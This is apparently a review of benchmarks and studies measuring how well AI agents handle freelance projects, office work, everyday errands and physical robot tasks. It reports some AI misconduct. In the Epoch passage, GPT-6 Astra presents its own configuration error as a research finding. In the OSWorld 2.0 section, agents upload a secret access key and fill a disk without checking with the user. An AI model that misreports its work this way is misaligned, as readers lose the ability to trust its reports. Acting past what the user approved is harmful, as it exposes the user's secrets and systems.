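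In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure from the company's more detailed data. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and he argues that the gap is widening. Ho's question about ten-minute tasks therefore still applied in late 2026, at least to work that requires an 80% success rate.

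The gap is probably smaller than Naam's ratios suggest. He compared the companies' figures with horizons inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not with horizons that METR had measured. The companies and METR may also measure task time differently. If OpenAI's times refer to its own staff, who know the code, the same tasks would take METR's contractors much longer. At the 5-to-18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found, 2 hours 13 minutes of staff time corresponds to between 11 and 40 hours of contractor time.

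OpenAI's agents succeeded by themselves at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Familiarity with the code can't explain why success varied so much.

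## Tests built from paid work, and studies of AI in use at work

Research and programming, the work covered by OpenAI's and Google's records, are a small part of what people do for pay. Other researchers have tested AI on tasks from many occupations, such as preparing a quote for a customer or animating an advertisement. The results depend heavily on the kind of work. In February 2026, the best AI systems matched or beat a professional on 74% of the tasks in the GDPval test and 4% of those in the Remote Labor Index, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for Epoch AI.

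### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects had taken professionals over 6,000 hours and cost about $144,000. The average project took 29 hours, but half took less than 12. The work included architectural plans, product animations, music, simple games and data analysis. The researchers left out physical work, teamwork and anything that required talking to the client. They kept 230 of the projects private to keep them out of AI training data.

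One project, a bathroom redesign, shows how the test works:

1. The agent receives the client's brief and files, here a scanned floor plan, photographs of the site and measurements.
2. It produces the work the client ordered: a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of the new bathroom.
3. Three people compare the result with the professional's. They decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

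The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would have agreed about as often. The researchers also audited every project marked as a success, which is more reassuring.

| Results published | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
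| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5 first scored 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that the testers had evaluated it on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% corresponds to about 35 successes in 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%. Its current score of 15.8% matches 38 successes in 240, which suggests that the testers later completed the set and that Fable 5 passed three of the remaining projects.

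The November scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of its new model. They correspond to 43 projects for Fable 5.1 and 99 for Fable 5.2, so the number more than doubled between two versions of the same model. Independent confirmation would make this stronger evidence.

Better test conditions also contributed to the rise since 2025. Agents originally had one hour, $30 per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and a larger budget ($150 for Fable 5). A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. The original 2.5% therefore probably understated what AI could do. But the longer time limit and added software did not produce the later scores on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with both.

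#### How projects fail

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures of the 2025 agents into overlapping groups. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or unfinished parts 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies 14.8%. One agent supplied an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Agents often failed to notice such mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking the work means looking at it closely or trying it out.

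The successful projects were mostly sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, data collection and interactive charts. They also tended to pay little. Manus's six had earned the professionals $1,720, or 1.2% of the whole set's value.

Later failures are harder to spot. In its update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that runs the test with Scale AI, describes a ring that Fable 5 designed. The ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were too crude for professional work. On the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was bare and misshapen.

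The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, but it missed many of these faults. The Center had adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, yet it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% from human evaluators. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to detect the fake bathroom picture, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but its scores are a poor guide to how much work a client would accept.

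### Office and professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, used 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The work in these occupations is done mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote in a spreadsheet, using a price list and international standards available online. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

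Experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. In 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons on the 220 public tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

Human parity on this test is a win-or-tie score of 57%, not 100%. With 14% of comparisons tied, two equally skilled professionals would each win 43% and lose 43%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% was therefore already well above human parity on these tasks. The same reasoning applies in part to the Remote Labor Index, where a second competent freelancer would probably not match the original in every project.

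Some of the early failures were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, and over half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn its pages into images and check them, the squares disappeared. Together with their other new instructions, this raised its win rate by five percentage points.

OpenAI has since built a harder version for its own use, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That gain shows progress, but not how close either model comes to a professional.

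#### Finding the right files

Unlike GDPval, which supplies the information needed for each task, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to find it. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 simulated projects, sending messages and producing spreadsheets, reports and slides. Each project produced an average of 166 files. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that required agents to use those files.

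In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio. It has to find the company's valuation spreadsheet, take the share price from it, find the earnings per share in the right set of annual accounts, and divide the price by the earnings. If it uses the wrong file at either step, its answer will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

Experts wrote a checklist of about four requirements for each task, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. An AI judge marks each item. It is more reliable than the judge used for the freelance projects because it mostly checks specific facts, and it agreed with experts on 98.5% of items. At launch in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 24.0%. With partial credit, it would have scored 39.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 30% a month later, and stronger models have appeared since.

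Every agent tried every task eight times, which shows how consistent each agent was. Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the 480 tasks on every attempt and 36.7% at least once. It therefore passed about 64 tasks every time, passed 112 only some of the time and failed 304 every time, so an employer could safely give it only the 64.

The 24.0% may understate how well the agents would do on an ordinary day's work, because the experts tested the tasks on leading models while writing them and revised them to be difficult. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how unrepresentative this made the tasks.

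### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Images, video, sound, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Information supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Standard | As good as a professional's work, and acceptable to a client | As good as a professional's work | Every item on a checklist |
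| Best score at launch | 2.5% | 47.6% | 24.0% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably due mainly to the type of output. Language models have been trained far more to produce text and spreadsheets than to edit video or build 3D models. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index favours visual work because its judges had to assess the results in a web browser. The agents also had to use free substitutes for programs, such as Photoshop, that don't run on the test's operating system.

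Task length does not seem to explain the difference in scores, even though the freelance projects take people four times as long. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. A model may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes illustration or coding work that would take a person hours. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet its scores are well below GDPval's. The Center for AI Safety does not calculate time horizons from the freelance projects because METR's method assumes that longer tasks are harder, which was not the case here.

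The standards differ too. A GDPval win means only that an expert preferred the AI's work to a professional's, so an analyst's report with a small fault might still win. A freelance project must also be fit to deliver, and a corrupted video file fails that requirement.

### Tasks without a workplace

Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that improve on all three tests to become more useful in practice, but judge the tasks "too self-contained to indicate full automation". The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It can't ask what the client meant or show a draft, and it doesn't need to know the company's policies or what a colleague agreed to last week. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this objection by removing context from GDPval's instructions, and the model's performance fell.

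Brand and Burnham think that if AI reached top scores on these tests, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every task still counted as a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

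One failure shows why the last third can matter most. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. The rest of the work was competent, but a reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that these two newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, as did four others. But these results cover only work that AI has not yet taken over. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, AI could take over much of the institute's work without ever passing the test.

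Partial credit makes a similar difference on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 professional tasks from 55 fields. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% with partial credit but passed only 45.9% of the tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

### Ratings from thousands of workers

The largest study of AI on work tasks, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers far more occupations than these tests. The study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks for which a language model might reduce the time needed by at least 10%. They then wrote examples of 6,648 tasks, had 41 models attempt them, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work.

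Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without changes, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal tasks had the lowest rate of usable answers, 49.8%. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69.0%, but the tasks covered only the parts of those jobs that involve text.

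#### Gradual gains across all lengths

Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI improves in "crashing waves" or "rising tides". In a crashing wave, success drops steeply as tasks get longer, so models soon go from failing most tasks of a certain length to completing most of them, and workers who do those tasks have little warning. In a rising tide, success drops only slightly as tasks get longer, and each new model does somewhat better on tasks of every length.

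They fitted the same type of curve as METR:

ln(odds of a usable answer) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

The results from Mertens and colleagues give AI a 68% chance of producing a usable answer on a ten-minute task, 62% on a 100-minute task and 55% on a 1,000-minute task. Making a task ten times longer lowers that chance by only six or seven percentage points. They conclude that progress on ordinary text work appears to be gradual and spread across many tasks at once. METR's newer estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 fall much more steeply with task length, from 80% on 49-minute tasks to 50% on 4.9-hour tasks, which are only six times as long.

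The best models improved from about 60% to 70% on 1.5-hour tasks between spring 2024 and summer 2025. Yet the same study estimates that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's recent figures. Both results follow from the flat curve:

1. A rise from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the logarithm of the odds.
2. Making a task ten times longer subtracts only 0.27, so the gain offsets a 43-fold increase in length (10^(0.44/0.27)).
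3. A 43-fold increase is 5.4 doublings. Over 15 months, that is one doubling every 2.8 months, close to the published estimate.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete can grow quickly even when their reliability on any particular task grows slowly. A model that succeeds on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks is replaced 15 months later by one that succeeds on 60% of 65-hour tasks, but the chance of success on any particular task rises by only about ten points.

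The curve may look flatter than it is. Workers estimated how long each task would take, and errors in those estimates blur the difference between short and long tasks. Long jobs may also become easier when researchers turn them into written requests with the background supplied. But the freelance projects also show a flat relationship, and their times came from the people who had done the work.

Progress can be fast even when the curve is flat, because the whole curve can rise quickly. Results jumped from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of Claude Fable. The MIT data stop in 2025 and cover only text, so they can't rule out sudden gains in video or design.

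Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend in their data continues, the best models will produce usable answers to 88–97% of the tasks by 2030, depending on the tasks' length. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power or improvements in methods may slow. The projection covers only tasks that GPT-4 had already classified as suitable for a language model.

### Productivity in real workplaces

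In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps people get more work done. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may be badly wrong.

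These programmers were hard to help because they already knew their code. Kwa and colleagues had found that people who maintain a project can finish tasks in a fraction of the time an outsider needs. The tools were also from early 2025.

METR began a follow-up later that year. Programmers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. The follow-up probably understated the benefit of AI, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without it, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it.

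Speeding up individual tasks may not lead to a matching increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Some of the extra code may have had little value. But releases could lag even if all of it was useful, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

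If writing code takes 36% of the time behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was. The team can then release about 30% more software. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the result, but the example shows that time spent on other work can be enough to explain a large gap between coding activity and releases.

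### Capability, adoption and bottlenecks

AI fails the Remote Labor Index because its capability is limited, at least with the tools it had, and not because adoption is slow. The testers gave the agents the jobs, the software and plenty of time, and people still judged most of the work unacceptable. The same is true of Epoch's staff tasks.

Slow adoption is a better explanation where AI does well on tests but people still do the work themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change too. Slow adoption explains less in programming, where some of METR's volunteers no longer wanted to work without AI.

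Even a willing employer may gain little if somebody has to check everything. A simple formula gives the average time per task when a worker tries AI first and redoes any work that fails:

average time = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task by hand

GDPval's tasks take about seven hours, and its experts needed a little over an hour for each comparison. If a worker spends one hour checking the AI's result and redoes the task when the result is bad, a success rate of 47.6% brings the average time to 4.7 hours, a saving of about a third. At a success rate of 14%, the worker saves nothing. This assumes that the worker catches every bad result and can't reuse any part of it. A missed error could do far more harm than the time saved is worth, while a good partial draft would make AI worth trying at lower success rates.

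Clients may also respond to AI by ordering different work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to ask for AI, so this doesn't show that AI caused the larger budgets. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat a 41.3% automation rate as a forecast that 41.3% of freelance work will disappear.

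Other parts of a job can limit the gains even where AI is capable and widely used. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers and found that the core activities of their professions took up only 47% of their time. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. If AI did all the core work instantly and nothing else changed, each professional could handle at most 1.9 times as much (1/0.53). For larger gains, AI would also have to take over some of the meetings and messages, which are largely missing from the tests.

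## Everyday errands and chores on a computer

Shopping, booking travel, filling in forms and moving figures from one program to another need no physical work and usually no professional training. By late 2026, AI agents could do most of the steps in many such errands, but they often failed to complete the whole errand correctly. A score of 70% or 80% on a test of errands can therefore overstate what agents can do if the test gives credit for unfinished work.

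### Personal errands in LifeVal

OpenAI released LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks, on 2 November 2026. The tasks range "from finding childcare to managing finances and government paperwork", according to OpenAI's *LifeVal*. To choose them, OpenAI started with large surveys of how people spend their time and excluded activities that an assistant can't take over, such as sleeping. It then asked 3,995 people where they would most like help.

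Playtech's *ChatGPT vrea să îți facă viața mai ușoară* (2026) reports that about 100 users wrote the tasks, listed the personal information a model would need and set the marking criteria. They had to show that they knew what a good result looked like. For example, anyone proposing a financial planning task needed several years' experience working with a financial adviser, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*.

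凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026) describes a set of 148 tasks. In one, a parent wants three candidates for a full-time nanny job, and the model must search the applicants' CVs for people who know first aid, don't smoke and would work for $25 to $30 an hour. Models can also use the user's past ChatGPT conversations, which might mention a food allergy that matters for a meal plan. Two AI graders, both built on GPT-5.6, mark the work. One checks whether the model did what the user wanted, and the other looks for cheating and gives a zero if it finds any.

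GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) lists the scores on five example tasks that OpenAI published:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Finding a home that fits a family's budget and needs | 100% |
| Organising volunteers before a flood | 98.0% |
| Arranging to watch a match with a grandmother who lives far away | 96.3% |
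| Choosing a kindergarten after a move | 93.1% |
| Planning meals for a parent with diabetes | 90.4% |

These five average about 96%, so they make the model look better than its overall score does. A score like 93.1% on a single task suggests that LifeVal gives partial credit. If so, the 80% doesn't mean Astra finished four out of five errands.

Astra most often failed by giving wrong information or bad advice, according to 凤凰网. Partial credit can understate how serious these errors are, since a meal plan for a diabetic parent could meet nine of ten criteria and still be dangerous because it fails the tenth.

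Scores also fell sharply when OpenAI removed the extra background from the tasks. 凤凰网 takes this as a sign that models struggle to pick out the one relevant detail from a long chat history. Few people give all the relevant background when they ask for help with an errand, so models may do worse in daily use than on the full tasks.

OpenAI built LifeVal, ran it on its own models and says it used the benchmark over the past year to "measure and improve" them. When developers use a test to improve a model, the model usually improves more on that test than on similar tasks. Outsiders can't measure how large that difference is for LifeVal because they don't have the full task set, the scoring code or the margins of error, as IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* points out.

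The use of AI graders is another reason to doubt LifeVal's scores. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did. LifeVal's graders work from specific criteria, which should make them more accurate. A lenient grader would also have raised the scores of both old and new models, so the 31-point rise is stronger evidence of progress than the 80% score is of reliability.

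### Longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0

An independent test gives a more detailed picture of where agents fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced 108 computer jobs, both everyday and professional. The typical job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. One of them is an expense claim:

1. The agent reads a guide to the company's claims website, which is old and awkward to use.
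2. It finds the right amounts in a pile of messy receipts and matches them with emails and bank records.
3. It looks up missing employee details in an earlier claim.
4. A new email arrives while it is working and changes what it should claim.
5. The evidence turns out to be inconsistent, so the agent must ask the user about it before checking and submitting the claim.

An AI model plays the user and answers such questions. At the end, the software checks the computer's state against a list of conditions, 27 per job on average. The researchers report both partial credit for conditions met and full completion.

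| Model, at its best setting | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Opus 4.8 finished only about a fifth of the jobs, so each finished job cost roughly $350 ($72.40/0.206). GPT-5.5 cost about $196 per finished job.

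When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it reported OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores appear to include partial credit, because Sol's 65.7% is a plausible step up from GPT-5.5's 49.5% under that rule and a very implausible one from its 13.0% under full completion. Astra's score is therefore better compared with the 54.8% that Opus 4.8 earned in partial credit, which makes the gain about 18 points. Comparing it with Opus 4.8's full-completion score of 20.6%, published in June, would mix the two scoring rules and suggest a threefold improvement in three months.

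Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran its own test and agents can have different tools. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that can type commands to the operating system as well as click and type in programs. The gain in speed, from about 75 minutes per job with Sol to about 40 with Astra, is easier to interpret because both figures come from OpenAI.

### How small errors add up

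Partial credit can be high while full completion is low, even if an agent rarely makes a mistake. Suppose that a job has twenty steps of equal value and that an agent does each one correctly 96% of the time, however the others went. On average it earns 96% in partial credit. To finish the job, it has to get all twenty steps right:

chance of full completion = 0.96²⁰ = 0.44

The agent therefore finishes only 44% of its jobs. To finish 90%, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

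Correcting mistakes also helps. If the agent repaired half of its errors, it would get 98% of steps right and finish 67% of 20-step jobs (0.98²⁰). The agents in OSWorld 2.0 had plenty of room to improve here, since they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors.

An agent's errors cluster in certain jobs. If Opus 4.8 had met each of 27 conditions independently with a 54.8% chance, it would have finished fewer than one job in a million. It actually finished about one in five and averaged about 43% in partial credit on the rest. How much errors cluster varies between models and tests, so nobody can work out Astra's rate of full completion from its 72.6%.

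In *OSWorld 2.0*, longer jobs were harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models with results broken down by length completed a job that takes more than 163 minutes. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index showed no such decline. A likely reason is that the steps in *OSWorld 2.0* jobs depend heavily on one another, so a wrong figure copied early on can spoil everything that follows.

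### Automating office workflows

Astra made its largest gain over its predecessor on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. For example, a model would have to copy new customers' details from emails into a database, not just explain how to do it. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 41.4%, and Goldstuck reported in *AI is now superior to humans* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%. An office that handed over workflows like these would still need somebody to check them, because even Astra earned less than half of the available score.

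The improvement was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, where Sol scored 53.6% and Astra scored 59.3%. The full exam has more than 1,000 professional tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents work in real software on Windows or Linux, and graders compare the files the agents produce with reference answers the agents can't see. The exam tests the use of graphical interfaces less than OSWorld 2.0 does, because only 34% of its public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

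Depending on how it was scored, Astra's 59.3% could look much better or much worse than Gemini 4 Carbon's result. On version 1.1 of the exam, Gemini scored 77.4% with partial credit and 45.9% when only fully completed tasks counted.

### Running a small business

Running a shop involves many small errands over weeks, and earlier decisions affect later ones. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine by emailing suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model earned more on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model failed badly in some runs. A model might act as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, fail to restock the machine and then spend the rest of the run on irrelevant messages. These failures did not tend to begin when the model's context window filled up, so that was probably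 not the main cause.

Anthropic tried the same idea with real goods in *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and let staff talk it into discounts. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools for tracking costs and stock, the shop mostly stopped losing money. But the agents still agreed to requests too readily. They were ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

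Better tools can prevent a shop from selling below cost, but they don't teach an agent to recognize when a customer is taking advantage of it. The models in these trials date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are better evidence about the kinds of mistakes agents make than about how often current agents make them.

### Which failures have shrunk

Agents have become much better at seeing and using what is on a screen. Earlier agents could identify the right button but narrowly miss it, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* illustrates with a smartphone agent. In spring 2025, the best systems scored a little over 40% on the short tasks in the original OSWorld, and in 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that difficulty with basic control of programs no longer explains most failures on long jobs.

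Precise visual work is still difficult for AI agents. On tasks that depend on exact shapes or layouts, GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% with partial credit and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%. Agents that work from screenshots can also miss moving objects, such as a pop-up window that has moved by the time they click on it.

Running out of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, has also become less of a problem. In OpenAI's tests on LifeVal, GPT-5.2 was the only model that failed some tasks because it had used up its token allowance.

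Keeping track of a long job was a bigger weakness in OSWorld 2.0. Agents forgot conditions the user had set, missed messages that arrived while they worked, and confused old information with new. They did worst when they had to work out something nobody had told them directly, such as an employee number that appeared only in an old report. The detailed analysis covers models from the first half of 2026. Astra's higher score suggests that some of these failures have since become rarer, but it doesn't show which ones.

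Agents also made poor judgements about what the user would want, often guessing when they should have asked. In one OSWorld 2.0 job, an agent uploaded a software project to the code-hosting service GitLab without noticing that the files contained a secret access key. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of storage left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. In both cases, a careful human assistant would have raised the problem with the user first.

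Many real websites try to block automated visitors, and their layouts change without notice. OSWorld 2.0 leaves out these difficulties because, to keep the test repeatable, the researchers built their own versions of 31 sites, including email, banking and team chat. An agent could therefore do well on the benchmark and still be unable to get past the first page of a real online shop. A more capable model would not necessarily solve this, because the shop's owner decides whether to let agents in.

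## Robots tested on household, shop and industrial tasks

Unlike errands on a computer, housework, shop work and factory work require a machine that can see, move and handle objects. About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to Market Business News, but most repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car, and provide little evidence of general capability. Autonomous robots, which perceive their surroundings and decide how to move, provide better evidence. By late 2026, they did some narrow jobs reliably in places arranged for them. In the largest trial in unfamiliar homes, a robot completed three kinds of chore a little more than half the time.

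### Epoch AI's review of fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on fourteen physical tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026. They judged each task by whichever robot did it best and gave it one of five grades:

- **Early research stage:** robots have done only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings.
- **Significant limits in the lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
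- **Validated in the lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings, so real-world use is worth considering.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, at an acceptable standard of safety and quality.

| Task | Grade | Evidence in February 2026 |
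|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots grilled meat and made a sandwich, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Robots plugged cables into easily reached ports, not inside a cramped case |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Robots handled keys, earphones and shoelaces, typically 3–5 times slower than people |
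| Water plants | Significant limits | One robot sometimes poured water on the leaves and the floor |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots loaded dishwashers or wiped surfaces, but none did the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | A humanoid achieved about 95% accuracy over an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
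| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | One company reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | A robot put things away and made beds in new homes, often not at the first try |
| Transport a person in a building | Pilot | Autonomous wheelchairs carried passengers at Narita Airport |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Wheeled robots and drones served small zones in a few cities |
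| Pick and place varied items | Production | Warehouse robots worked with an estimated reliability of over 99% |
| Manoeuvre underwater | Production | Submersibles carried out commercial inspections |

The grades depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks. The battery maker CATL says that its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, so that task might have earned a much higher grade than cabling a PC. The cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, so a robot that made three dishes perfectly would still fail it. We therefore can't infer from the table what share of physical work robots can do.

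#### Transfer and speed

Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, or success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Most of the object-handling robots in their review use a foundation model, a neural network trained on broad data, which engineers then train further on a particular task, often in one setting. A robot that can load one dishwasher may fail with another dishwasher or with different plates.

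One robot could unlock a door and a lockbox, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks. DYNA Robotics had much stronger evidence of reliability. Its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% met the required standard. However, a household's clothes vary much more than commercial customers' towels. Homes are also harder to keep constant than warehouses, because families buy new pans and move the furniture.

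The review found good evidence of transfer for only two of the six household tasks, folding laundry and tidying. In one demonstration, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before.

Speed matters less. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day, as Rivière and Denain point out, which makes up for part of the difference. In 20 hours, a robot that takes 2.5 times as long as a person does the equivalent of an eight-hour shift, while one that takes four times as long, like the package sorter, does only five hours' worth of work. In an empty house, a slow robot takes up little of its owner's time, so a robot that took all afternoon to clean any kitchen would be more useful than a fast one that could clean only the kitchen it had trained in.

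### How demonstrations can flatter robots

Some robots that appear to work by themselves are teleoperated, meaning a person controls them from a distance, so the chores they complete don't show what they could do alone. Rivière and Denain thought that a video of the home robot NEO watering plants did not appear to show autonomous action. NEO's maker, 1X, has taken orders for it at $20,000. Market Business News reports that the robot will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise difficult chores. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but people had to take control in many unusual situations.

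Teleoperation during training is a different matter. Many robots learn from recordings of people operating them, and they can still be fully autonomous afterwards.

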